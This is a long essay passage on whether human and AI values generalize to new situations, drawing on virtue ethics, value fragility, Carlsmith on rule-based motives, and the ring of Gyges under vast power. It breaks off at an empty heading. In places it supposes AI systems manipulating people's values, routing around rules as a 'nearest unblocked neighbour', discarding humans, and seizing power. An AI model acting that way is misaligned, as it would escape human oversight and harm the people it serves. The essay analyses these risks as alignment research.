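Philosophers of character have argued about those differences since the late 1990s, when Gilbert Harman and John Doris drew on social psychology to attack the idea that most people have virtues or vices. Christian Miller, who has his own theory in the dispute, sets out their argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016). Doris says that a *global* character trait has two main features. It is stable, meaning that it reliably shows in conduct when similar situations recur. It is also consistent, meaning that it shows across many different situations, including ones that make the conduct difficult. A temperate person drinks moderately every time she visits the same restaurant, and also at home, at airports, and when alone.

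Doris and Harman disputed consistency, not stability, mainly by citing experiments on helping and harming. In one from 1969, people heard a crash from the next room and a woman screaming, as if a bookcase had fallen on her. Seventy percent of those who were alone tried to help, compared with 7 percent of those sitting with a stranger who did nothing. In the best-known version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, 65 percent of participants followed orders to give another person what they believed was a lethal electric shock. In another version, two authority figures gave contradictory orders at 150 volts, and participants stopped at once or one step later. In a third experiment, 88 percent of people who had just found a dime in a phone booth helped someone pick up dropped papers, compared with 4 percent of those who had not. Researchers have had trouble replicating that result, although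 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many other studies of mood and helping found a similar pattern.

Most people behaved well under some conditions. The trouble for virtue is that things with little or no moral importance, such as a stranger's silence, seemed to decide whether they did. Doris and Harman concluded that most people lack traits like compassion, though Doris allowed that a few people might have them. He also accepts that most people have *local* traits, which are reliable within a narrow type of situation. The clerk may have ledger-honesty, and quite possibly desk-honesty, without being honest. Ordinary usage fits this distinction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* observes that we are unlikely to call someone honest if she tells her friends the truth but consistently lies to her parents and teachers.

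Doris would accept that a value generalizes only if it shows reliably in what people do, across situations that vary widely in how much they encourage it. This standard concerns action, so an experiment in which people fail to help cannot by itself show that they did not care. The psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver argue that people in these experiments were confused and afraid of embarrassing themselves, and did not realize how strong this fear was. If so, fear of embarrassment might have held back a bystander whose compassion was undiminished. The distinction matters for understanding what people value, even though the person in need goes without help either way.

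Outside the laboratory, Philpot and colleagues studied 219 security-camera recordings of public aggression in three countries. At least one bystander intervened in about 91 percent of the incidents, but on average fewer than 4 people intervened and more than 16 were present. Anyone who cites the recordings as evidence of how well compassion holds up has to choose between measuring how often victims get help and how often individual bystanders give it.

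### Sensitivity to reasons

The most common reply to Doris and Harman is that virtue is rare. Plato and Aristotle thought so too, and an ideal can be good even if most people fall short of it. I don't think the experiments can refute this defence of virtue ethics.

But if virtues are the values that generalize and few people have virtues, then few people's values generalize. The reply is compatible with the claim that some people's values generalize, but it doesn't support the claim that this is common.

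Rachana Kamtekar's reply is more ambitious, because she disputes what consistency is. In the Aristotelian tradition, she says, virtues are dispositions to "respond appropriately—in judgment, feeling, and action—to one's situation". Suppose the clerk puts the failed test in her summary because the council needs to know about it, but leaves out the name of the worker who reported it because the council doesn't need the name and he could lose his job. She has responded to the reasons in each case, though an observer who counted omissions would find her inconsistent. For Kamtekar, someone whose value generalizes should act differently when the reasons differ.

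Kamtekar adds that consistency is relative to the person's own values, goals and plans, so conduct that puzzles an outsider may make sense to the person. Taken alone, this would excuse too many people, since a thoroughly corrupt official's bribes also make sense given his outlook. Her account also requires practical wisdom, which means deliberating well about what makes for a good life in general. That rules out the corrupt official, but someone then has to judge what counts as deliberating well. The clerk's case is easier because what she did at lunch was wrong by her own values.

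Other defenders suggest that the people in the experiments did have compassion, but that a competing virtue outweighed it, such as obedience in Milgram's laboratory or trust in the stranger who stayed calm. This may be true of some of them. But if we accept this explanation without independent evidence, we could excuse almost any lapse the same way. The clerk, for example, could say that love for her daughter outweighed her honesty.

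Some philosophers have looked for support in a psychological model that resembles shard theory and is decades older. Walter Mischel and his colleagues studied children at a summer camp and described each child by a profile of "if... then..." patterns. One child rarely became verbally aggressive when other children teased him, while another often did. In Mischel's model, the same personality produces different behaviour in different situations, and situations are alike when they mean similar things to the person. Someone who hears criticism at the bowling alley and at the office may become defensive in both. Likewise, the clerk's honesty will probably extend to summaries if she thinks of a record as anything that other people rely on, but it may not if she thinks of a record as figures in columns.

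The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two warnings about this model, and both apply to shard theory. First, a profile of triggers could be a virtue, a vice or neither, so Doris and Harman could accept much of the model and keep their conclusion. Second, the psychologist John Johnson complained that the model merely relabelled common-sense ideas about beliefs and desires.

### Mixed traits

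Aristotelians often sort people into four types. The virtuous do the right thing gladly, the continent do it after a struggle, the incontinent know what is right but fail to do it, and the vicious do not care. The clerk at lunch is a clear example of incontinence. Miller (2023) wants philosophers to abandon this scheme because fifty years of psychological research suggest that moral character is much more complicated. He thinks most people have *mixed traits*, which are global in that they operate across many kinds of situation, but combine morally good dispositions with bad ones and so are neither virtues nor vices.

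A 2014 review of Miller's book *Moral Character* gives an example. If an experimenter makes people feel guilty, for example about breaking a camera, they become more inclined to help a stranger who drops some candy shortly afterwards, even though the guilt has nothing to do with the stranger. One explanation is that helping makes the guilty person feel better. A disposition to help for that reason could operate nearly anywhere, so it would generalize very well. But it would be closer to "help when I need to think better of myself" than to kindness, and it would do little for a stranger when the person already felt fine.

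Miller's view therefore separates two questions that Doris's tends to treat as one: how widely a trait operates and how good it is. A mixed trait can operate as widely as any trait could, but for kindness itself to generalize, in his sense, the person must also be moved by the right things. Miller also holds that a virtue such as honesty comes in degrees, but that below some threshold it is too weak to count as honesty. He says he has heard that personality psychologists dislike such thresholds, which is understandable, because someone has to decide whether a clerk who would refuse £10,000 but accept £20,000 counts as honest. His theory also has the awkward consequence that most people who call a neighbour kind are mistaken, though they may mean something less demanding by the word.

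### What a friend would have done

Doris asks what people do in the situations they meet. Philip Pettit's book *The Robust Demands of the Good* also concerns situations that never arise. You may do me a favour today, but I have your friendship only if you would also have done it had things been different, for example if I had been less amusing or you had been busier. Likewise, I enjoy your honesty only if you would also have told me the truth in a range of other circumstances.

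Pettit (2018), in *Restating the claims*, limits the range to situations in which the reasons of friendship or honesty still apply, no weightier consideration overrides them, and nothing excuses the person from acting on them. A threat to her daughter's life might excuse the clerk, but school fees would not. Within those limits, Pettit includes even extremely improbable situations. He borrows an example from an Oscar Wilde comedy in which a woman attaches great importance to her suitor's name. A lover's care should survive the discovery that the beloved has a name she dislikes, however unlikely that is.

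This differs from wanting good treatment to be probable. Let f(w) be 1 if the clerk tells the truth in scenario w and 0 if she does not, and let p(w) be the probability of that scenario. Her expected truthfulness is the sum of p(w)f(w) over all scenarios. If the chance of a bribe is one in ten thousand, her weakness for bribes hardly affects the sum. Pettit's condition is that f(w) = 1 for every scenario in the relevant range, so a single scenario in that range where she lies for a bribe violates it, however improbable. He softens this by allowing that a disposition may only approximate such a guarantee.

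Pettit argues that whether people should care about things that will almost certainly never happen depends on the kind of danger. People get vaccinated to lower their odds of catching a virus, but when the danger lies in another person's will, they want security. This is why they welcome the law's protection even when their neighbours are well disposed towards them. A friend who would drop you for a large enough reward doesn't give you that security, because you are at the mercy of anyone who might offer one.

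On the strict version of this view, if the clerk would have taken £20,000 at any time in the last ten years, she was not honest during that time, even though she kept accurate records. The bribe revealed her lack of honesty rather than causing it. Likewise, if extraordinary abilities would leave the reasons for kindness in place, what the kind neighbour would do with them bears on how kind she is now.

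Pettit requires the disposition to hold across a wide range of circumstances but, surprisingly, says it need not be very stable over time. Someone's honesty in today's conversation can therefore be robust in his sense even if she becomes a liar next year. The clerk's honesty, by contrast, persisted without being robust.

### New beings

Values also have to generalize to beings that nobody had in mind when the values formed. Someone's *moral circle* is the set of beings whose interests they count as mattering in themselves. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes describes two ways an AGI's moral circle could go wrong. It could leave out beings that should count, making the AGI as indifferent to humans as most humans are to bacteria, or it could include things that should not count, leading the AGI to spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

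He traces both errors in people to inborn detectors that respond to features like faces, ways of walking, speech sounds and soft touch. These detectors reliably pick out family members and exclude bacteria. Individuals and cultures differ on the cases in between; some people, for example, care about the feelings of flies.

People often have a motive for leaving someone out of their kindness. Byrnes argues in *Social drives 1* that this motive comes from Sympathy Reward, the same reward that makes people kind. Sympathy Reward makes a friend's suffering unpleasant to witness. People can stop the unpleasantness by helping the friend, but also by looking away, or by coming to see the sufferer as an enemy, as unimportant, as not quite a person, or as really doing fine. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that anyone ever pays attention to a suffering friend than that people look away. He suggests that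 people like to think of themselves as compassionate, that anxiety holds their attention against their will, and that love and other social drives play a part.

In the clerk example, h falls because t has risen. The clerk would be doing the same thing if she decided, with the builder's money in mind, that a summary isn't really a record. From outside, this looks like honesty that never extended to summaries, but it did extend to them and then weakened. Someone who wanted to correct it would need to know which had happened, because more information about summaries would help if her honesty had never extended to them, but probably not if it had weakened.

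The motive to include too much seems weaker. Byrnes's real-life example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who tried to help the company's language model LaMDA because he thought it was sentient. Worry can also lead people to include too much, as when someone cannot shake the thought that insects may be suffering on a vast scale and builds a story to fit that worry. Byrnes takes no position on whether insects are sentient. He also claims no theory of which beings objectively matter, so "error" here means a departure from what the AGI's makers hoped for.

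Researchers disagree about which of the two errors to expect by default. Beren Millidge (2023), in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, argues that feeling others' emotions as one's own follows from the way brains learn to predict reward and did not have to evolve as a special ability. If he is right, concern should spread by resemblance, and indifference needs explaining. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that brains readily attach different feelings to things that are somewhat alike. For example, a person can love feta and dislike tofu. This shows that resemblance is not enough to make concern spread, but food is very different from pain, and the example leaves open how often people keep another's pain separate from their own.

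### Caring about bees

Byrnes imagines people who regard bees as little machines but come to care about them after reading a blog post, or after their friends and idols start to care. He thinks the word "generalization" oversimplifies this shift, because understanding and motivation are changing together.

Suppose a woman already cared about anything that can suffer, and the blog post persuaded her that bees can. She has the same value as before and a new belief about bees, which is generalization in the plainest sense. Her concern for bees should fade if the evidence turns out to be bad, and similar evidence about crabs should lead her to care about them too. Now suppose she came to care about bees because friends she admires did. Her concern would then depend little on evidence about insect nervous systems, and it might change a great deal if caring about bees went out of fashion. She has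 a new value, or perhaps only a new way to satisfy an old wish for approval, though a concern that starts this way can outlast the friendship.

It may also be that, before she thought about bees, nothing in her settled whether her concern was for people, for animals with faces, or for whatever can feel pain. Her treatment of her friends and her dog would have been the same under any of the three. When bees came up, she had to settle the question, and neither "the same value" nor "a new one" describes the result very well. The clerk was in a similar position when she first had to decide whether honesty covered omissions. It seems best to call the result generalization to the extent that the earlier concern explains it, which will often be a matter of degree.

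This affects what we can infer from a growing moral circle. If many people come to care about bees because of what they already cared about, that is evidence that human values extend to new cases. If they were following their friends, it is mainly evidence that people follow their friends, who might next time lead them to narrow their concern.

Byrnes tentatively prefers to settle this for an AGI by tuning its detectors to people and not to animals. Animals would then do well to the extent that people want them to, and he thinks people mostly do want that when it requires no sacrifice from them.

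## Robust to what: the changes that test values

The woman who came to care about bees met a new kind of being while the rest of her life stayed the same. Other changes test values differently, and a value that survives one change may not survive another. A man who has refused bribes all his life might still fall for a swindler. Someone whom no swindler could fool might still neglect his friends once he owns a video game that can take their place.

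Machine learning researchers sort failures in a similar way. *Unsolved ML Safety Problems* (Hendrycks, 2021) divides robustness into two problems. The first is rare events, such as an ambulance in front of a green light, which a self-driving car may never have encountered in training. The second is adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a system fail. The lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Avin, 2018) add self-modification to the list. People face all of these, and a few others.

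### Seven kinds of change

A person in some situation *s* chooses from a set of options *A*. A change can affect the situation, the options, how thoroughly she searches them, or the values she uses to rank them. It also matters how fast the change comes and whether someone is steering it. The invented people below illustrate seven kinds of change, but they are not evidence of how often values survive such changes.

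Sometimes only the *circumstances* are unfamiliar, and the person's abilities stay the same. A nurse who has always told patients their diagnosis directly takes a job in a country where many patients want their families to hear it first. Her respect for patients holds up if she finds out what each one wants and acts on it, even though she now behaves differently.

*Incentives* can change while the work stays the same. Suppose a dentist on a salary moves to a practice that pays her for each filling. Her concern for her patients is robust to the change if she fills the same teeth she would have filled on a salary. This is the easiest case to check, because the medical reasons for a filling haven't changed, so the money probably explains any difference in her conduct.

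*New technology* adds options to *A*. A man visits his mother every Sunday so that she won't be lonely, and then a company starts selling a companion app that can chat with her all day. His concern holds up if he decides by whether the app makes her less lonely, but not if he decides by whether she stops complaining, even though the two usually happened together until now.

In *deliberate manipulation*, someone else chooses a person's situations for their effect on him. Suppose a sect recruits a student and persuades him that his visits put his parents in danger. He may stay away because he still loves them and believes the lie. His love has survived if it would lead him to go home once he learned the truth. If he learns that the recruiters lied and finds that he no longer cares, they have changed his values as well as his beliefs.

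Change can also come *too fast for moral thinking to keep up*. A 23-year-old whose ideas about fairness come from sharing a flat inherits a company and has a week to decide which of its factories to close. With ten years' experience, she might work out what fairness requires of an employer. For now, her commitment to fairness is robust if she recognizes that she doesn't yet know what it requires and puts off any decision she can't reverse.

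*Self-modification* changes the person who does the ranking. A medical student trains herself not to feel distress at the sight of blood. Her compassion holds up if she can now operate calmly but still wants to spare her patients pain. In a discussion of such changes with Filan, Pope said that most people would be happy to take a pill that made them better at programming in JavaScript than in Python, but they want to go on being good people. He thinks we learn which parts of ourselves to protect partly from other people's reactions and partly from applying our preferences to themselves. This suggests that a value holds up if the person would have endorsed the change beforehand. But this standard is weak against a long series of small changes, because even if each new version of a person approves the next step, the last version may be someone the first would have refused to become.

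*Hard optimization* means searching the options thoroughly for whatever scores best. A head teacher who wants children to learn sets out to raise exam results by any method that works. Her concern for learning is robust if she rejects methods that raise results without teaching the children anything. Unlike new technology, hard optimization can test her values without giving her new options. She could always have found reasons to send the weakest pupils home on exam day, but she had never looked for such methods.

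These changes often come together. Vast power would bring most of them at once, and would also remove other people's ability to object.

### Human safety problems

Researchers who study such weaknesses in AI often treat people, who supply the goals and correct the mistakes, as the safe part of the system. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early digital money proposal, questioned this in two short posts in 2018. The AI Alignment Forum's *Human-AI Safety* page lists both among the most relevant posts on the subject.

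Dai starts by observing that learned systems tend to have trouble with distribution shifts and adversarial examples. He sees no reason to expect human values to be different, since people also learned their values in a limited range of situations. The wiki page *Human safety problem* quotes a description of humans as "a really badly designed AI", safe only in the sense that it has passed tests on a narrow range of inputs.

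He first argues that even a helpful AI could trigger these weaknesses. It might give people so much power so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up, and the answers they drew from their values would be essentially random. It might invent entertainments they can't resist. An AI that tries many possibilities to find what people like best is also, in effect, searching for inputs on which their judgment fails. If people ask it for help with moral philosophy, it may produce wrong but extremely persuasive arguments.

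Dai accepts that people would invent new addictions without AI, but he expects AI to make things worse by speeding up technology more than it speeds up our understanding of how to handle it safely. In the second post, he borrows an idea from the theory of computation to suggest one way this could happen. He worries that some approaches to alignment would mostly speed up intellectual work whose results are relatively easy to check, which may not include philosophy.

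The second argument concerns AIs that people use against each other. An AI that tries to change someone's values can easily measure its success by checking whether the person has accepted the new values or begun to act on them. There is no such measure for an AI that tries to protect the person, because nobody knows a general way to distinguish manipulation from useful discussion. The person could refuse all contact with outsiders, but she would lose the conversations through which her values might improve. Dai adds that people with simple goals have an advantage in such a contest over people with complicated values and doubts about them.

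He also gave an example of a situation where moral instincts stop being a reliable guide. Suppose a computer game accidentally evolves creatures that seem to be sentient. May the player shut it down? May she if she saves the game first but never means to resume it? What if identical creatures are living in other copies of the game? Our instincts about killing formed when death was permanent and nobody had a copy, so there is little reason to trust them here. Never shutting the game down could also be wrong, because it might waste resources that could do more good elsewhere.

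Several people doubted that the comparison with machine learning is very close. One researcher pointed out that people can reason explicitly, which should help them notice when a situation is strange and their quick reactions are unreliable. Adversarial examples in current systems are failures very close to the training data, whereas explicit human reasoning has worked well far from the environment in which it evolved. Dai replied that people can reason wrongly for a long time before they get it right, and that only the few who are especially good at reasoning may ever do so.

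Another critic trusted instinct more than reasoning. In this critic's view, if a theory of society implies that a whole class of people must die, the gut feeling that this is wrong is the safer guide. Dai came to think that instinct and reasoning should check each other. When they disagree, people feel confused, and the confusion can stop them from acting on a bad argument. But the check fails when both err in the same direction, as often happens when someone wants a conclusion to be true. Dai suggests that humans defeated this check in Nazism and cults, and he doubts that it would hold against an AI that searched much harder for ways to defeat it.

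Nobody in these exchanges denied that people judge badly in some situations. They disagreed about how many. Dai had once thought of human failures as rare bugs, but came to think that people behave sensibly only in a small range of situations and badly outside it. Results about image recognition can't establish this about people, and cults show that manipulation can work but not how often it does. His argument is better as a challenge to anyone who plans to rely on human judgment in situations no human has faced. They need a reason to trust that judgment, and its good record in ordinary life is a weak one.

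Dai proposed that an AI should answer ultimately to idealized people, such as simulated humans living together in a familiar and supportive environment. The AI would treat what it learned from real people as evidence of what the idealized ones would want, so it could correct for the corruption if real people's values became corrupted. One researcher objected that people who are in a situation may judge it better than people reasoning about it from afar. The researcher dropped this objection after another pointed out that the idealized people could choose to have the same experience once they were ready for it.

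### The visit and the drug

An extra option can expose a previously unnoticed difference between two values. For example, a woman is deciding what to do for a friend. The table uses invented numbers to show how much each option improves the friend's welfare and how much he thanks her.

| Option | Friend's welfare | Thanks received |
|---|---|---|
| Visit him | 8 | 7 |
| Send a gift | 5 | 5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
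| Give him a drug that forces gratitude | −10 | 1,000 |

While only the first three options exist, someone who wants her friend to do well and someone who wants to be thanked will both rank the visit first and the gift second. The correlation between the two columns is about 0.995, so an observer could watch the woman for years without finding out whether she cares about her friend doing well or about being thanked, and she may not know herself.

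Then someone invents a drug that fills the friend with endless gratitude while the rest of his life falls apart. Of the four options, the drug is the worst for his welfare but produces by far the most thanks. The correlation between welfare and thanks across all four is about −0.91.

If the woman gives him the drug because she wants thanks, her value has survived the change, since she wanted thanks before it too. It was a mistake to infer from her visits that she was kind.

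In practice, she might never think of drugging him. Pope holds that human values lie partly in which plans come to mind, and a crude ranking does little harm if a person applies it only to ordinary, decent plans. But the same habit can also mislead people into expecting decent behaviour where there is no reason for it. Pope told Filan about an experiment that punishes groups of beetles for breeding too quickly. When asked what will happen, people first imagine, wrongly, that the beetles will nobly restrain themselves.

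Someone who wants only thanks could therefore keep visiting her friend all her life. But a salesman who offered her the drug would end this protection, as would an AI adviser that considered every possible option for her.

### Superstimuli

A *superstimulus* is something artificial that triggers an inborn or learned response more strongly than the things that originally triggered it. Sweetness is the usual example. When ripe fruit was the sweetest thing available, people choosing food by taste would often have picked the same food as people choosing by nourishment. Ice cream is a newer option that tastes very good but nourishes poorly. Aspartame goes further, since it is much sweeter than sugar and supplies hardly any calories.

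Carlsmith notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* he criticizes, pay special attention to such technologies, including condoms, the familiar example from the evolution analogy. But a superstimulus leads someone to fail by her own values only if she cared about what the old trigger indicated. A couple who use contraception because they want sex and don't want a child have made no mistake by their own standards. A man who wants company may be failing by his own standards if he spends every evening with a game that only makes him feel he has it.

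In the online discussion where he argued that most people would not destroy the world, Pope cited people's reluctance to stimulate their own reward circuitry directly. A critic thought this was only half true. Many people who avoid heroin because they don't want to become addicts still overindulge in sweets, pornography and video games. Both observations seem right, and together they suggest that people can resist a superstimulus when they see it as a threat to other things they value, but do worse when each use seems harmless.

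The critic's real concern was an AI with the same weakness. AIs that learned to help people might do so sincerely while their abilities were roughly human, but once they were far more powerful, they might discard people in favour of artificial "humans" that were easier to help. Pope thought that such substitutes would probably be sentient, because unconscious people, such as sleepwalkers, behave quite differently from conscious ones. The critic answered that this connection between behaviour and consciousness might hold only for the kinds of minds that exist so far. For example, image-generating programs presumably take no pride in the beautiful pictures they make, though someone in the past might have expected anything with that ability to take pride in its work, because human illustrators do.

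### Value fragility

Value fragility is what the friend's case would become if an agent could search a vast range of options. Let U(a) be how good an option *a* is by the right values, and V(a) how good it is by slightly wrong ones. The error is

e(a) = V(a) − U(a).

An agent that maximizes V is maximizing U + e. Among ordinary options the errors are small, so the option with the highest V also has a high U. As the agent considers more and stranger options, one of them is more likely to have an enormous error, and the agent will tend to find that one when it searches for the highest V. If V is thanks and U is welfare, the errors are −1, 0 and 0 for the first three options and 1,010 for the drug.

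According to the thesis, this happens even when V is very close to U. The example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how small a mistake would be enough, because wanting thanks is not a slight variation on wanting a friend to do well. The same mechanism could in principle operate between two people whose values differ a little.

Fragility also depends on the kind of goal the agent has. Suppose a man wants his town to have at least one good library, but his idea of a good library is slightly wrong. Once the library opens, he is satisfied and has no reason to convert other buildings into libraries. The fragility thesis is most plausible when the agent's goal always favors having more of something and the agent is able to produce more.

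### Broad and narrow mixes

Pope rejects the usual conclusion from value fragility. He thinks an AI that learned as people do would end up with many values, and that a broad mix is safer than a narrow one because it is less likely to leave out something important. An AI that maximizes smiles is dangerous because it cares about nothing else. If it also cared about happiness, it could satisfy both values by making people happy, which would make them smile.

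Pope gave two further reasons. First, values seem to multiply as they form. Evolution selected only for reproductive success, but it produced a reward system that responds to many things, and people who learn from that system come to value even more. Pope admitted that this pattern has only two steps. Second, he offered an explanation for why values *feel* fragile. What people value varies with the situation, and they can bring only a few of their values to mind at once. When they try to write a complete list, they get a small sample and notice that it omits something crucial. Pope thought they then mistake the incompleteness of the list for fragility in the values themselves.

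A participant in the same thread replied that a broad mix is also more likely to include something harmful. Suppose an AI learns from a person who presses a reward button when the AI pleases him. It might come to value his happiness, the number of times he presses the button, and the amount of some chemical in his brain. A future shaped by all three values might contain some happy people. Its diversity might also include copies of him with their hands wired to press the button ten times a second, grinning and full of drugs that feel horrible.

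The friend's case suggests that much depends on how the values in a mix combine. Suppose the woman gives weight *w* to her friend's welfare and 1 − *w* to thanks, and adds up the scores. The visit then scores 7 + *w*, and the drug scores 1,000 − 1,010*w*. She prefers the visit only if

w > 993/1011 ≈ 0.982.

A mix that was 95 percent concern for her friend would still lead her to drug him. If additional thanks stopped mattering to her above 10, the drug would score 10 − 20*w*, and any weight *w* on his welfare above one-seventh would stop her from drugging him. If each value could veto any option that scored worse on that value than doing nothing, she would reject the drug however little weight his welfare had.

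Pope thinks of behaviour as something like a negotiated agreement among values, which is closer to giving each value a veto than to adding up their scores. He also allows that one value might carry so much weight that it always overrides the others. Even if no value dominates, negotiation helps only with interests that some value represents, and it gives harmful values influence too.

Pope expected that if even a fairly small part of an AI's values favoured helping people, this would prevent the worst futures. That is plausible if the rest of its values are for worthless things such as paperclips, since a future with a few happy people and many paperclips is better than one with only paperclips. It is much less plausible if the AI also values harmful things. Pope's argument is therefore a good answer to the fear that an AI's values will leave something out, but not to the fear that they will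 include something terrible.

### Ruling out actions

So far, the woman has compared her options mainly by their results. Carlsmith argues that an agent can tolerate more error in its motives if some of them rule actions out instead. Suppose she has a rule against drugging people without their consent. She rules out the drug before comparing her other options. Even if she then ranks those only by the thanks she would get, she visits her friend, so the rule protects him despite her badly wrong goal.

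Such a rule differs from wanting fewer people to be drugged. In Carlsmith's example, a person with a strict rule against lying asks whether *this* action is a lie. She won't lie now, even if refusing means she will predictably tell five lies later.

Carlsmith compares sorting pictures of cats with searching for the most cat-like image. A program whose criteria for a cat differ slightly from ours may still sort new photographs correctly, because the difference seldom matters. But the image that best fits the program's criteria may look nothing like a cat, because the search favors images on which its criteria and ours disagree. He thinks following a rule is more like sorting than searching.

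An AI's idea of a value needn't be exactly right. Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. The AI would be as safe as an honest one, provided the two concepts also matched in the cases where dishonesty would be dangerous. Similarly, two honest friends may disagree about whether some far-fetched case counts as lying and still trust each other with money.

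Carlsmith also considers an AI that goes further and tries to take the *most* honest action available. If its idea of honesty is slightly wrong, it might do something strange. But while power is useful for nearly any long-term result, an aim that concerns only the character of an action doesn't automatically give the AI a reason to seek power. This is why he calls such motives "less dangerously fragile", though he presents this as his current guess and asks for better arguments on both sides.

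He also grants that if an AI optimizes extremely hard for long-term goals that are not exactly right, and gives no real weight to any that are, the outcome will be roughly worthless by human standards. He thinks the goals of AIs built with current techniques would probably not be exactly right. He accepts that people will want some AIs to spend years pursuing results, such as making money for a business. For those AIs, a rule against breaking the law is an obstacle to the goal, and a capable planner will tend to find ways around it.

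Researchers call this the problem of the *nearest unblocked neighbour*. A woman who wants thanks and has a rule against drugging her friend might secretly bankrupt him so that she can rescue him. If she adds a rule against that, she may think of something stranger. Carlsmith thinks the problem is worst when an AI has very many ways to take over the world, so he wants developers to limit what the AI can do as well as what it wants to do.

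The rules also need the right weight. Carlsmith's best guess is that absolute prohibitions would be a mistake, so a large enough benefit can outweigh any rule. In the friend's case, a penalty for using the drug has to exceed 993 to stop someone who wants only thanks. A penalty just above that would be far too small if a stronger drug would bring 5,000. But if the penalty were in the millions and she were unsure what counts as a drug, she might be afraid to pour him a glass of wine.

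An AI's understanding of the world may also change so much that its old concept of lying no longer applies in the same way. Carlsmith agrees that the stranger an AI's motives are, the harder it is to predict how they will work in a new case. He is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that refusals could keep such AIs safe, but he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on them in AIs smarter than people.

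Much of ordinary human morality also takes the form of rules about what one may not do to others. The kind neighbour might be wrong about what is good for her town and still be safe to live beside, as long as she won't override people for their own good. Nearly everyone has a rule against inflicting extreme pain on others, yet most participants in the best-known version of Milgram's obedience experiments followed orders to give another person what they believed were extremely painful electric shocks. They broke the rule because a man in authority told them to continue, without needing a clever way around it.

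## Kindness among equals and values under vast power

Milgram's participants were obeying a man in authority, which someone with vast power would never have to do. *Vast power* here means the ability to get one's way against everyone else combined, without fear of detection or retaliation. If the kind neighbour had it, nobody could stop her, shame her or refuse to deal with her, and some researchers suspect that these checks are much of what keeps people decent.

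### The objection from equal power

In 2022, Turner and Pope urged alignment researchers to study how people come to care about things. A commenter replied that many researchers had already thought about why humans treat each other well and had concluded that many of the mechanisms would not carry over to AI. The commenter's first reason was that people have roughly similar amounts of power, and they care much less about far weaker creatures, such as animals. The second was that someone who had held all the power in the world since birth, and had learned that destroying the opposition settles any conflict, would probably not care much about other people.

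The first reason concerns whom people care about, and the second concerns how they learn to care. The neighbour learned kindness while she was as weak as everyone else, whereas a child emperor never had to learn it. Perhaps people need equals to become kind but not to stay kind. Then the neighbour would be safe and the emperor dangerous, and the makers of an AI would want it to form its values among others who could stand up to it. But if people keep learning from reward throughout their lives, as Byrnes believes, the neighbour would start to learn in her first years of vast power what the emperor learned as a boy.

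Pope answered that people vary enormously in how much they care about those weaker than themselves, but rejected the idea that this makes humans too flawed to learn from. Another participant, a vegan, pointed out that some people value animals for their own sake despite being far more powerful than animals. The participant added that alignment researchers need to make only one artificial mind care about the weak, not a whole civilization, and can model it on the unusual people who do.

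This answers the commenter's first reason fairly well. A cow can't punish the vegan for eating it or thank her for abstaining, so her concern for it doesn't depend on its power. Her concern may still depend on other people's power. She lives among humans about as strong as she is, some of whom admire her for what she does, and she needs their company and cooperation. Vast power over humans as well as animals would remove that dependence.

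### The ring of Gyges

The question is at least as old as Plato's *Republic*, written in the fourth century BC. One of its characters, Glaucon, tells of a shepherd, an ancestor of Gyges of Lydia, who finds a ring that lets him become invisible at will. He uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon says that if a just man and an unjust man each had such a ring, they would end up doing the same things.

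Glaucon doesn't claim to believe this. He argues it as strongly as he can because he wants Socrates to refute it. He says justice comes from an agreement. People would most like to wrong others without being punished, and would least like to suffer wrongs they can't avenge. Most people can't get what they'd like best or avoid what they'd like least, so they agree to leave each other alone. A man strong enough to do wrong with impunity would be mad to join such an agreement. This is the same objection from equal power that people applied to machines more than two thousand years later.

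Socrates spends most of the remaining dialogue arguing that injustice damages the soul of the person who commits it, so a just man has reason to stay just with or without the ring. Even if he is right about what people have reason to do, we still don't know how many of them would do it.

The ring is also a milder test than vast power. It hides the shepherd, but guards who seized him before he put it on could have executed him, and he needed the queen's help to kill the king. Someone with vast power could ignore the guards, would need no accomplice, and could do things that an invisible man could not attempt.

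### Why ordinary kindness cannot settle it

A simple model shows how little everyday good behaviour reveals about what a person would do with the ring. Suppose someone could gain *g* by doing something harmful. Let *v* be the strength of her own aversion to the act, *p* the chance of getting caught, and *c* what getting caught would cost her. She refrains when

v + p × c ≥ g.

Two shopkeepers could each cheat a customer. One has no objection to cheating (*v* = 0), and the other hates it (*v* = 15). For both, *c* = 60. The table shows what each does as the other numbers change.

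| Situation | p × c | Shopkeeper with v = 0 | Shopkeeper with v = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary day: g = 10, p = 0.2 | 12 | Refrains | Refrains |
| Almost no chance of getting caught: g = 10, p = 0.001 | 0.06 | Cheats | Refrains |
| The same chance, with far more to gain: g = 1,000, p = 0.001 | 0.06 | Cheats | Cheats |

A customer who has bought from both of them on ordinary days for twenty years can't tell which one hates cheating. He can infer from a refusal to cheat only that *v* is at least g − p × c, which here is −2. Even a shopkeeper who slightly enjoyed cheating people would have refused. More years would not help, because the conditions would be the same. More shopkeepers would not help either, because even if everyone in town behaved well under these conditions, the town might contain many people like the second shopkeeper or none. Pope's claim that the vast majority of people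 would not destroy the world with unlimited power therefore needs better support than the fact that most people are decent neighbours.

Some moments in ordinary life come closer to the second row. People leave tips in restaurants they will never visit again, and experimenters can arrange for participants to act anonymously. Such cases can show that *v* is above zero, but not that it is large, because the gains are small.

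In the third row, the second shopkeeper hates cheating exactly as much as before, but she cheats because the gain is now large enough to outweigh her aversion. If she had treated cheating as ruled out, she would never have weighed the two, and she would have refused at any *g*.

The model holds *v* fixed while everything else changes, which may be wrong. It also leaves out power's effect on *g*, which can go in either direction. Someone who can have anything she wants has no reason to cheat a customer out of ten pounds. People do a good deal of ordinary wrong because they are poor or afraid, and vast power would remove both causes. But it would also bring temptations that nobody else faces, such as the chance to silence a rival for good or redesign a town.

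The gain *g* does not have to be selfish either. If the neighbour believes she could end all unhappiness in her town by drugging the water supply, she sees an enormous gain, all of it for other people. An indifferent ruler would not be tempted to do this.

### When the other side cannot retaliate

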